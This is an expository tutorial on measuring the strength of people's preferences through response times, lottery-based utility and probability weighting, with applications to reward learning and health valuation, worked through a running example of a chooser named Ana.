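The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top. Each place goes to one of the remaining comparisons with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its gap. Suppose that Ana chooses B over C faster than A over B, and that the gaps are 2 and 1. The probability of this ranking is

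e²/(e² + e + 1) · e/(e + 1) = 0.49.

If the gaps were swapped, it would be 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Ranking comparisons by response time only orders the steps by size, so we need enough intermediate outcomes to determine the ratio between two steps, as with Ana's own comparisons of improvements.

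Kaufmann and colleagues introduced the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model estimates the sizes of utility gaps. It is the correlation, across many pairs, between the absolute values of the true and estimated gaps. A value of 1 means that the estimated gaps are accurate except for their unit, and 0 means that they contain no information about size. If Ana's true utilities are 1, 2/3 and 0 and a model estimates 1, 0.1 and 0, the correlation over her three pairs is only 0.10, although the model ranks A, B and C perfectly. Researchers can calculate it exactly only in simulations, where they know the true utilities.

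In simulations where some groups were slower than others, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61 to 83 percent as much data. Shuffling the response times made the method clearly worse, so the benefit came from the times and not just from the training procedure. A rival method that used a fixed formula to convert each time into a gap did worse than ignoring times, because it didn't allow for differences in speed between groups.

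Kaufmann and colleagues then tried using response times recorded while people judged AI-written text. The data set, MultiPref, contains judgments from 227 crowdworkers, four for each pair of answers. The researchers grouped the times by annotator and by text length, but the resulting reward model performed poorly. They suggest that the recorded times were too long because annotators also had to rate how strong their preference was, judge several qualities and justify their answers.

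The same method worked well when agreement among the four annotators replaced response times. It was 3 percentage points more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench 2 test, and it matched that model's accuracy with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. However, agreement is a measure of the group and doesn't show how strongly any one annotator prefers an answer.

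### Other reasons for a slow answer

A slow answer can mean that Ana is nearly indifferent, that the options are hard to compare, or that she is being careful. The difficulty of inferring the cause from the time alone is called the reverse-inference problem. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that one researcher could conclude from a slow answer that the person is very well informed, while another could conclude from the same answer that they have no evidence either way.

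Repeating the question separates some of these explanations. The table uses the drift-diffusion model, starting from a drift and a boundary of 1:

| What changes | Picks the preferred option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 0.76 s |
| The utility gap halves | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Evidence accumulates half as fast | 73% | 0.92 s |
| The boundary rises to 1.5 | 95% | 1.36 s |
| Reading takes 0.5 s longer | 88% | 1.26 s |

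We can therefore use Ana's consistency to tell a weaker preference from extra care or extra reading. But a comparison that is hard to evaluate produces the same data as a weak preference, so we need other evidence to tell those two apart, such as whether she answers faster and more consistently when the wording is simpler.

Long texts are the biggest problem for judgments of AI answers. At four words a second, an extra 100 words add 25 seconds of reading, while the average decision times for Ana's two pairs differ by only 0.28 seconds. When reading time distorts the results, her times rise with word count even among pairs she chooses between equally consistently. Subtracting an estimated reading time helps only if the estimate is accurate to a fraction of a second. She may also decide while she is still reading, and then the time after she finishes doesn't measure how long the decision took.

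Practice and fatigue also change people's speed over a session. Konovalov and Krajbich left their first gambling experiment out of their later analyses because each question depended on a person's earlier answers. The questions moved towards indifference, which slows responses, just as people were getting faster, so the two effects could offset each other. As with ratings, repeating a few early questions at the end reveals such changes.

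Distraction occasionally produces very long response times, which especially harm the slowest-tenth method. For the snack data from Clithero's experiment, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* removed responses faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean. Using only the order of times limits the damage, because a one-minute pause counts no more than a ten-second pause if either would be the slowest in the group. The interrupted comparison still ranks last, however strong the preference is.

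A deadline cuts off the slowest answers, which are the most informative about where a person is indifferent. In the waiting experiment, Konovalov and Krajbich excluded the 2.6 percent of questions that people didn't answer within the 3-second limit. If the missed questions are mostly ones where the person likes both options almost equally, excluding them makes weak preferences look stronger. Signs of this include a cluster of answers just before the deadline and a higher rate of missed answers on pairs that the person decides inconsistently.

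Attention can change the drift without any change in preference. Some researchers who track eye movements model this by giving more weight to the option a person is looking at. Suppose that Ana's utilities for A and B are 1 and 2/3, and that she gives half weight to whichever option she isn't looking at. The drift is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 while she looks at A, and 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6 while she looks at B. It averages 0.25 if she divides her time equally, but 0.42 if she looks at A for 70 percent of the time. If a layout makes her look at A more, her preference for A will therefore seem stronger than it is. Researchers can detect this by swapping the positions of the options and checking whether her response times and choices change.

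### Boundaries that fall as time passes

Ana may also require less evidence the longer she deliberates. Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2018 that this can be the best strategy, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues recount. Suppose that Ana doesn't know how much she would like either option, and that thinking about them takes effort. If her evidence is balanced after half a second, she has learned little, and one option may still turn out to be much better. If it is still balanced after ten seconds, the options are probably about equally good, so she would lose little by choosing the wrong one and there isn't much point in continuing. The boundary should therefore fall towards zero as she deliberates.

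A constant boundary would make sense if she already knew the size of the gap and only had to find out which option was better. Then she would learn nothing new from balanced evidence about how much was at stake, however long she had been thinking.

The data would differ between the two cases. If the boundary at time t is b(t) and the drift is v, the odds that a choice made then is for the preferred option are e^(2·b(t)·v). With a drift of 1, Ana picks the preferred option 88 percent of the time when the boundary is at 1, but 73 percent once it has fallen to 0.5. With constant parameters, her slow choices would be as consistent as her fast ones.

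Real choices look more like the first case. In Konovalov and Krajbich's data, the utility estimates matched 89 percent of people's faster gambling choices and 80 percent of their slower ones. For choices about waiting, they matched 79 and 71 percent. Slower choices tend to be between options that are closer in utility, which explains part of the difference, but the pattern remained after adjusting for the estimated utility gap. A falling boundary, a drift that varies between repetitions, or a starting point that favours one option would each produce this pattern.

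The formula for drift can be extended to a changing boundary. Let P(t) be the share of choices at time t that favour the preferred option, and L(t) its log odds. Then b(t) = L(t)/(2v), and the average evidence at the moment of choice is still v·E[T]. Together these give

v² = E[(2P(t) − 1)·L(t)]/(2·E[T]),

where the average in the numerator is over all her choices. With a constant P, this is the earlier formula. Suppose instead that Ana is 95 percent consistent in the faster half of her choices and 70 percent in the slower half. Using only her overall consistency of 82.5 percent would put the drift about 18 percent too low. If this happens for one pair and not the other, it changes the ratio.

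Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki returned to the model with Whitney Newey in *Testing the drift-diffusion model* (2020), which provides a statistical test that allows the boundary to take any shape. The choices at each moment determine the drift and the boundary, which together imply a distribution of response times. If the recorded times have a different distribution, the model does not fit the data with any boundary. The test requires many repetitions of the same choice because it estimates how consistent the person is at each moment.

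### Recording and checking the times

A researcher who wants to use response times can design the task to expose most of these problems:

1. Record when each text appears, when the person finishes reading and when they choose. Ask for the choice before any ratings or reasons, so that the clock stops at the decision.
2. Randomise the order of the pairs and the position of the options. Avoid a deadline, or set one that people rarely reach, and record missed answers.
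3. Repeat some pairs, far enough apart that the person is unlikely to remember the first answer. Include a pair with an obvious answer, which gives a rough measure of non-decision time, and one with two nearly equal options, which should be among the slowest.
4. Compare times only within groups of answers from the same person about texts of similar length. In a long session, separate early answers from late ones too.
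5. Check that the slower choices in each group are the ones people reverse more often. If slow choices are just as stable as fast ones, the times probably reflect reading or care.
6. Fit the model to part of the data, once with the real times and many times with shuffled ones, and compare how well the fits predict the remaining choices.

Researchers should shuffle the times within the groups. Otherwise the real times could predict better merely because they identify slow readers or long texts. It also helps to fit a model to the choices alone, since a method can predict better with the real times than with shuffled ones and still do worse than a model that ignores the times. A researcher should use the times only if they improve the predictions in each comparison by more than chance would explain.

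## Offering lotteries and correcting for how people treat probabilities

With lotteries, a researcher can measure the strength of Ana's preferences even if she never wavers and always answers at the same speed. To get a chance of A instead of B, she has to accept some risk of C. The risk she accepts should be small if B is nearly as good as A and large if B is nearly as bad as C.

### The conditions behind a lottery scale

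Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to give a consistent scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five conditions, which apply to outcomes, to lotteries, and to lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries:

- Completeness: she prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z, and the same goes for indifference.
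- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other one is worse.
- Independence: if she likes X at least as much as Y, then replacing Y with X in a lottery never makes the lottery worse for her.
- Reduction: she cares about the final probability of each outcome, not about how many stages the lottery has.

They proved that a person meets these conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that she ranks all lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Those utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the ratio between any two of her utility differences is fixed.

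Independence is the main assumption that lets us calculate a lottery's utility by averaging the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose we set the utility of A at 1 and C at 0, and Ana finds B exactly as good as a lottery that yields A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. We then call the utility of B 2/3, which so far is only a record of her answer to one question. If we offer her a coin toss between B and C, independence allows us to replace B with the lottery she finds equally good, without changing how much she likes the coin toss. She then has half of a 2/3 chance of A, which by reduction is a 1/3 chance. The coin toss is therefore worth 1/3 to her, which is also the average of 2/3 and 0.

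The same replacement works for every lottery. If outcome i has probability qᵢ, and Ana finds it as good as a chance pᵢ of A with C otherwise, then the whole lottery is as good as a single chance of A equal to

q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ.

This is the lottery's expected utility. Ana prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one, so she ranks all lotteries by it.

People often violate independence. Suppose someone prefers B for certain to an 80 percent chance of A, but prefers a 20 percent chance of A to a 25 percent chance of B, and gets C whenever they don't win. The first preference requires u(B) to be above 0.8. The second requires 0.25·u(B) to be below 0.2, which means u(B) is below 0.8, so no value of u(B) fits both choices. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the probabilities in both choices are in the ratio 4:5.

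Continuity can fail too. If C is death, Ana might say she would refuse any gamble that includes it, however small the risk, and then no lottery would match B. But most people accept tiny risks of death for modest gains, by driving to a restaurant, for example, so her answer may not match her behavior.

### Searching for the point of indifference

The standard gamble turns the theorem into a procedure:

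1. Choose the best and worst outcomes, here A and C, and set their utilities at 1 and 0.
2. Offer Ana a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
3. Raise p if she takes B, and lower it if she takes the lottery.
4. Stop when she is indifferent. The lottery's expected utility is p·1 + (1 − p)·0, so u(B) = p.

Ana is indifferent at p = 2/3, so her utility for B is 2/3. The gaps of 1/3 and 2/3 give the ratio of 1:2.

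The researcher doesn't have to know the best and worst outcomes in advance. If Ana later mentions an outcome E that is better than A, and finds A as good as a coin toss between E and C, then 1 = u(E)/2, so u(E) = 2. If F is worse than C, and she finds C as good as a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of F, then 0 = 3/4 + u(F)/4, so u(F) = −3.

Asking Ana for the probability that makes her indifferent is quick, but such direct questions are prone to bias. Abdellaoui and colleagues instead inferred indifference from choices, using a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible probabilities. Ana's search might start at p = 1/2, where she takes B. She then takes the lottery at 3/4, B at 5/8, the lottery at 11/16 and B at 21/32. After these five choices, the probability that makes her indifferent must lie between 0.656 and 0.688, which puts the ratio between 1:1.9 and 1:2.2.

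A mistake early in the search can greatly distort the result. If Ana mistakenly takes the lottery at 1/2, the search never goes above 1/2 again, and the ratio comes out at about 1:1. To guard against this, Abdellaoui and colleagues first had people mark the range in which they were unsure, and also repeated one choice from each search. People made the same choice at least 92 percent of the time.

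A researcher can also keep the lottery fixed and vary the sure outcome, if that outcome can change in small steps, as money can. The sure amount that Ana finds as good as the lottery is its certainty equivalent. Suppose she finds $40 as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, then u($40) = 1/2, and her certainty equivalent for a coin toss between $40 and $100 has a utility of 3/4. Experimenters often use a price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure sum that rises from row to row. The row where Ana switches to the sure sum shows her certainty equivalent.

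### When two thirds counts as a half

Both methods assume that Ana treats a stated probability of 2/3 as 2/3. Many people seem not to. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, probability weighting replaces each stated probability p with a weight w(p). If x is better than y, and neither is a loss, a lottery that yields x with probability p and y otherwise has the value

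w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y).

In most experiments, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Drawing on earlier studies, Abdellaoui and colleagues put the average weight people give to a probability of 1/3 at about 1/3, and to a probability of 2/3 at about 0.51.

If this average holds for Ana, her answer means u(B) = w(2/3) = 0.51. The gaps are then 0.49 and 0.51, so their ratio is nearly 1:1 instead of 1:2.

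If her two preferences were truly in the ratio 1:2, she would be indifferent only when w(p) reached 2/3. That happens at a probability of about 0.86 on the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A researcher who ignored weighting would conclude that the ratio was 0.14:0.86, or about 1:6.

The correction's accuracy depends on the curve used. Abdellaoui and colleagues applied one average curve to everybody, though they acknowledged that individuals differ. If Ana's own weight for 2/3 is 0.60, the ratio is 1:1.5. If it is 0.45, her preference for A over B is the stronger of the two. We can't tell from her answer which weight is right, because it gives one equation, u(B) = w(2/3), with two unknowns.

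One way around this is to use lotteries in which the better outcome has a probability of 1/3. People on average give that probability a weight close to 1/3, so the average person's certainty equivalents need no correction, though Ana may weight it differently.

### Making the weights cancel

In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced the tradeoff method, which works without knowing the weights. Abdellaoui and colleagues used it with French francs, starting from t₀ = 5,000 and two smaller amounts, R = 2,000 and r = 1,000. A person compares these lotteries:

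- a 1/3 chance of t₀, and R otherwise
- a 1/3 chance of t₁, and r otherwise

The lottery with r pays 1,000 francs less in the likelier case, and the researcher looks for the t₁ that exactly makes up for this. The next question puts t₁ in place of t₀ and looks for a t₂ that makes up for the same loss. Writing w for w(1/3), the two indifferences are

w·u(t₁) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(t₀) + (1 − w)·u(R)

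w·u(t₂) + (1 − w)·u(r) = w·u(t₁) + (1 − w)·u(R).

Collecting the terms with w on the left gives

w·(u(t₁) − u(t₀)) = (1 − w)·(u(R) − u(r))

w·(u(t₂) − u(t₁)) = (1 − w)·(u(R) − u(r)).

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(t₁) − u(t₀) = u(t₂) − u(t₁). This holds for any weight above zero, as long as it is the same throughout. The starting amount has to be larger than R because w applies to the better outcome of each lottery.

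Repeating the question produces a series of amounts separated by equal steps in utility. In the experiment, the amounts averaged 5,000, 8,048, 11,002, 14,244, 18,023, 22,165 and 26,810 francs. The gaps between them grew from about 3,000 francs to over 4,600, so an extra franc was worth less to people at the top of the range.

If a series that starts at C reaches B after two steps and A after three, Ana's ratio is 1:2. Flats and medical treatments don't vary in small enough steps for this, but the researcher can build the series from sums of money and then ask Ana which sum she finds as good as each flat.

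The method is demanding because Ana has to compare two lotteries with four different amounts, and a series of six steps takes about forty choices if each step uses a halving search.

Errors also carry forward, because each answer is the starting point for the next question. Suppose Ana's first step is 50 percent too large and her next two are correct. The researcher places the amounts at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, when they really lie at 0, 0.43, 0.71 and 1. The ratio appears to be 1:2 but is really 1:2.5. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the error in the sixth amount is typically about 2.4 times the error in the first. In the experiment, the standard deviation across people rose from 1,318 francs for the first amount to 14,777 for the sixth, although much of that increase could come from real differences between people, which accumulate in the same way.

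Paying people according to their answers is difficult as well. If Ana knows how the series works, she can overstate t₁ so that later lotteries contain larger prizes. Utility is also close to linear for small sums, so only large ones are worth measuring. Abdellaoui and colleagues couldn't pay those out, so they used hypothetical amounts. They read other experiments as showing that real payments make people's choices between simple lotteries less noisy and somewhat more cautious, but have little other effect.

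### Is it the risk or the difficulty?

Probability weighting might be a response to difficulty rather than risk. A lottery is harder to evaluate than a sure thing, so people might fall back on rough guesses. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from lotteries while keeping them hard to evaluate.

Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 in this example, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

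The 184 people in the main sample overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued mirrors with many. This pattern was about 97 percent as strong as the same pattern in lotteries. People who showed it more strongly with lotteries also tended to show it more strongly with mirrors (correlation 0.62). Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Among students offered payments five times as large, the pattern in mirrors was weaker, at 82 percent of its strength in lotteries.

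In *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to confusion. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who answered every question correctly, the median person valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn explains on the research blog Data Colada how careless answers can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks a random row on a price list from $0 to $25 values every lottery at $12.50 on average. That is far more than the average payoff of a 10 percent chance of $25, which is $2.50, and far less than that of a 90 percent chance, which is $22.50. About 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3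 percent in earlier studies.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates fell as they went along. Among participants who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still showed the pattern, as did about 75 percent of the incorrect valuations. Their valuations of lotteries and mirrors also remained correlated.

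This reply doesn't resolve the problem of careless answers. A few random answers are enough to pull an average towards the middle of the list. They would also fall mostly on the side that prospect theory predicts, more than 80 percent of the time for chances of 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent. The median is less sensitive to such answers, so it is the better guide to what a typical attentive person does.

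Newer evidence also favours the critics. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (*When Are Decisions Improvable?*, 2026) found the common ratio effect and an aversion to small risks in choices between lotteries. In similar riskless choices, both patterns became much weaker once the researchers highlighted that there was no risk or looked only at tasks that people had understood. So difficulty probably explains some of what looks like probability weighting, especially in confusing experiments, but not most of it.

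This dispute matters less for measuring Ana's preferences than it might seem. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational or as limited to risk. They derived it from general features of perception, and difficulty may partly explain it. If Ana's weighting is a mistake, we have even more reason to remove it from her utilities.

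The weighting does need to stay the same from one question to the next. Oprea replaced the price lists with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and this changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. A weighting curve estimated from price lists may therefore be wrong for Ana's answers in another format. The tradeoff method has an advantage here because all its questions have the same form and probabilities.

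Researchers can detect some confusion by including questions with a clear right answer. For example, Ana should never value a 10 percent chance of A above a 90 percent chance of A. Asking how confident she is works less well. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because they don't know whether the gamble will pay off, or because they are nearly indifferent. Researchers use the standard gamble to find the point where she is indifferent, so discarding answers near that point would throw away the most useful data.

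### Estimating utility from inconsistent choices

Even people who understand a lottery don't always choose the same way. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites research in which people offered the same lotteries again made the same choice only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. The paper therefore treats each choice as partly random and applies the Bradley–Terry model to the lotteries' expected utilities. Suppose Ana's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 2/3 and 0, and the noise scale s is 1/6. Offered B or a lottery between A and C, she takes B 73 percent of the time when the chance of A is 1/2, 50 percent when it is 2/3, and 27 percent when it is 5/6.

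As with choices between sure things, the data determine only the ratio of utility to noise, as Chen and Liu acknowledge. Setting the utility of A at 1 and C at 0 fixes the unit, and the noise is then measured as a fraction of the gap between them. Ana's ratio of 1:2 is unaffected because it depends only on the point where she is evenly split, which is 2/3 whatever the value of s.

Lotteries thus avoid the problem of unanimous choices. Even if s were so small that Ana almost always took A over B and B over C, the researcher could adjust the chance of A until she chose the lottery over B half the time. That chance would be the same if the noise were normal, or if its scale varied between lotteries, as long as the noise was symmetric and Ana followed expected utility.

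Chen and Liu's method estimates a utility curve for money without requiring a formula for it. The method finds the curve and the noise scale that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood depends only on the utilities of the amounts that appear in the lotteries, so the method estimates those utilities and joins them with straight lines.

It does require that utility rises with money, but never too steeply, and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. These restrictions help when there are few choices to learn from, but the last one rules out curves that Abdellaoui and colleagues found for several participants, for whom each extra dollar added more utility than the one before over part of the range.

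Chen and Liu also assume expected utility. If Ana weights probabilities and so is evenly split at 0.86 instead of 2/3, their method would put u(B) at 0.86, and collecting more choices would only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. They tested the method on a simulated decision-maker who followed the model, so the tests couldn't reveal this problem.

### Learning what an AI system should aim for

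Researchers who train AI systems to act, not just to answer, face the same question about what choices can reveal. A reward function gives a number to each step a system takes, and the system is trained to maximise the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. Since good reward functions are hard to write by hand, researchers often learn them from people's comparisons between courses of action.

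In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, since no learning method can tell these apart. The data are sufficient for a given purpose if every reward function in the group leads to the same result.

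Suppose a robot's possible courses of action end in A, B or C. As with Ana, comparisons between sure outcomes can't distinguish a reward function that gives them totals of 1, 2/3 and 0 from one that gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. If the robot can reach A reliably, this doesn't matter, because A has the highest total under both functions. Now suppose its only options are to reach B reliably or to take a route that ends in A half the time and in C otherwise. The risky route has an expected total of 1/2, so the robot should avoid it if B is worth 2/3 and take it if B is worth 0.1, but the comparisons can't show which value is right.

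Asking a person to choose between B and the coin toss settles it. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, enough comparisons of this kind determine the totals of all courses of action, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

They don't fix the reward for each step, but some of that ambiguity is harmless. Give every state s of the world an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Skalse and colleagues call this potential shaping. When we add up the discounted rewards over a long course of action, each state's number enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. All courses of action from that state therefore shift by the same amount, as if we had moved the zero of a utility scale. Lottery comparisons between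 them can't detect the change, and the robot's best course of action stays the same.

Whitfill and Slocum apply the same theory to language models. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, so it is in effect a lottery over answers. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the value of a model is the expected utility of its answer to each prompt, summed over all prompts.

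A researcher could therefore use lotteries to measure how much a developer values a better medical answer relative to a better email, by offering a choice between improving the email for certain and improving the medical answer with probability q. If the developer is indifferent at q = 0.05, expected utility implies that the medical improvement is worth 20 times as much. But on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, people treat a probability of 0.05 as about 0.13, which would make the medical improvement worth about 8 times as much. The more the two improvements differ in value, the smaller the probability at which the developer is indifferent, and the more the result depends on the correction for weighting. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay, which involves no probabilities, although people's wealth limits the amount they can offer.

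## Checking whether the methods agree for one person

Ratings, response times and lotteries can each give Ana a cardinal scale, and each scale can pass its own tests but still conflict with the others. Suppose that her comparisons of steps put B at 2/3 on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. Suppose also that her choices between lotteries satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that each outcome's lottery utility is the square root of its number on the first scale. A and C keep their values, but B moves to 0.82. Both scales rank A above B and B above C, but the ratio of her preference for A over B to her preference for B over C is 1:2 on the first scale and 1:4.4 on the second.

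Changing the unit or the zero point can't turn one of these scales into the other, so at most one of them measures strength of preference. To find the conflict, a researcher has to measure the same outcomes in both ways for the same person, because asking more questions of only one kind wouldn't reveal it.

### Does lottery utility measure strength?

When Ana considers giving up B for a lottery between A and C, she has a chance p of gaining the step from B up to A, and a chance 1 − p of losing the step from B down to C. If only the sizes of the steps and their probabilities matter to her, she is indifferent when

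p·(1/3) = (1 − p)·(2/3),

which gives p = 2/3. Her lottery utilities then equal her strengths of preference. The economist John Harsanyi argued that this is how people should treat risk.

But Ana might dislike gambling for its own sake and insist on an 82 percent chance of A. Her choices could still satisfy expected utility theory, because its conditions concern only preferences between lotteries, not the size of a step between two sure outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and William Baumol raised this objection in the 1950s, and Amartya Sen and John Weymark later used it against Harsanyi. Gerasimou agrees, and cites Kenneth Arrow's warning that these utilities reflect "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

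Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, separate the two influences with an example. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. The coin toss yields four on average, so economists would normally call this person risk-averse. But getting the first three oranges may matter as much to them as getting five more. In that case their strengths of preference fully explain the indifference, and Dyer and Sarin call them relatively risk-neutral.

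For amounts x of a good, let v(x) be the strength scale and u(x) the lottery utility. Dyer and Sarin compare how fast the two curves flatten:

m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x) and r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

A person is relatively risk-averse where r is larger than m, and relatively risk-seeking where r is smaller. Someone who judges money lotteries only by their average payoff has u(x) = x, so r is zero. If their strength scale is the square root of x, m is 1/(2x), and they are relatively risk-seeking, although economists would normally call them risk-neutral.

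If the curve linking u to v had a simple form, researchers could convert one scale into the other. David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant, which makes u a linear function of −e^(−kv) for a cautious person. With k = 1, a strength of 2/3 becomes a lottery utility of 0.77, and Ana's ratio becomes 1:3.3. Dyer and Sarin hypothesized that a person's relative risk attitude might also be the same for different kinds of outcome, such as a car's price and its appearance. If tests confirmed this, one measurement of k would be enough for both.

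Probability weighting could explain the gap without a separate attitude to risk. If Ana asks for an 86 percent chance of A because she treats 86 percent as 2/3, her utility for B is still 2/3. The tradeoff method can distinguish the two explanations because the probability weights cancel. If weighting is the only cause, steps of equal utility in a tradeoff series are equal in strength of preference. If lottery utility is instead the square root of strength, the last of six such steps is 11 times as strong as the first.

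### Four measurements of the same students

Abdellaoui and colleagues made this comparison. They recruited 50 economics students, dropped three who gave erratic answers, and paid everyone a flat 150 francs (about $25), since the sums in the questions were hypothetical. They took four measurements:

- Tradeoff method: all 47 students built a series of six equal steps from 5,000 francs.
- Strength judgments: all 47 built a second series from direct judgments, taking its first step from the tradeoff series.
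- One-third gambles: 34 students gave sure sums that were as good as a 1/3 chance of a larger amount and a 2/3 chance of a smaller one.
- Two-thirds gambles: the same 34 did this with a 2/3 chance of the larger amount.

The researchers fitted a utility curve to each student's answers and compared the curves. The first three methods did not differ significantly (F = 0.54, p = 0.58, where p is the probability of differences at least this large if the methods agree). When the researchers added the two-thirds gambles and analysed them with expected utility, the methods differed significantly (F = 6.39, p = 0.001). When they instead gave the probability of 2/3 its average weight of 0.51, the methods no longer differed significantly (F = 0.63, p = 0.6).

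To see what this means for a ratio, let C, B and A be 5,000, 18,023 and 26,810 francs, the start and the average fourth and sixth amounts in the tradeoff series. Joining the students' average answers with straight lines gives these rough estimates:

| Method | Utility of B | Ratio of the two preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff method | 0.67 | 1:2.0 |
| Strength judgments | 0.68 | 1:2.1 |
| One-third gambles | 0.70 | 1:2.3 |
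| Two-thirds gambles, expected utility | 0.88 | 1:7.4 |
| Two-thirds gambles, corrected for weighting | 0.75 | 1:3.0 |

The averages are also strong evidence against a square-root relation. Under that relation, the series of strength judgments would have ended at about 12,500 francs, but it ended at 30,161 francs on average.

### How much the agreement proves

Finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't prove that they agree. The conflict over the two-thirds gambles shows that this experiment could detect a gap as large as 1:2 against 1:7. It could easily have missed smaller gaps, and even 1:2 against 1:3 is a substantial disagreement. After the first step, every average amount in the strength series was higher than its counterpart in the tradeoff series, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.21. The last amounts differed by 3,351 francs on average, but the data are also compatible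 with a true difference of about 8,000. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students gave too much weight to the two starting amounts, which would stretch the series without changing the curve much.

The tests also compare averages, which could be equal even if each student's two scales differed, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. When the researchers fitted power curves, the standard deviation of the exponent across students was 0.70 for the tradeoff method and 2.04 for the strength judgments. With that much variation, Ana's two scales could differ a lot even if the averages matched.

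The measurements were not independent either. The strength judgments reused the first step from the tradeoff answers, and the gambles used the lowest and highest amounts in the series as prizes. The tradeoff questions always came first, so students may have carried over a habit such as adding a slightly larger sum each time. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the one-third gambles look quite different and gave similar results.

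The correction for weighting, which applied one average curve to everyone, failed for one method. In that method, students stated what chance of a smaller prize was as good as a 75 percent chance of the largest. Under expected utility, their answers partly conflicted with the results of the other methods, and correcting for weighting made the conflict worse. The researchers attribute this to a bias that arises when people answer in probabilities, and they note that the data were noisier. That may be right, but the standard gamble also asks for a probability, so the same bias could affect it.

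The experiment is good evidence that, for sums of money, weighting explains most of the average gap between gambles and strength judgments, but it is much weaker evidence that the methods agree for any one student.

### Ratings and gambles about health

Health economists give each state of health a number between 0 (death) and 1 (full health) so that they can weigh a longer life against a healthier one. When they have compared ways of getting these numbers, standard gambles have usually produced the highest and ratings the lowest. The time trade-off, in which people say how many healthy years are as good as a longer period of illness, usually gives numbers in between.

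Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Theoretical Foundation for Rating-scale Valuations*, asked 172 Swedish and Dutch students to rate descriptions of back pain and rheumatism, and to answer standard gambles about two of them. In one of their two groups, the average values were:

| State of health | Rating | Standard gamble | Gamble corrected for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
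| Milder | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| More severe | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

The step from the more severe state up to full health is 1.4 times as large as the step from death up to that state according to the ratings, but only about half as large according to the gambles. The last column applies Tversky and Kahneman's curve to the averages. This rough correction removes more than half of the gap between the two methods for the severe state and overcorrects for the milder one.

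George Torrance had proposed a power curve for converting ratings into gamble values:

1 − gamble value = (1 − rating)^β.

Torrance found that the conversion fitted group averages well. Bleichrodt and Johannesson fitted it to individual answers. For 30 years of illness, the exponent β was 1.59 for the milder state and 2.28 for the more severe one in one group, and 2.34 and 2.47 in the other. If Ana's rating puts B at 2/3, an exponent of 1.59 converts her ratio to 1:4.7 and an exponent of 2.28 converts it to 1:11. The conversion is of little use for measuring one person's preferences because the exponent varies so much.

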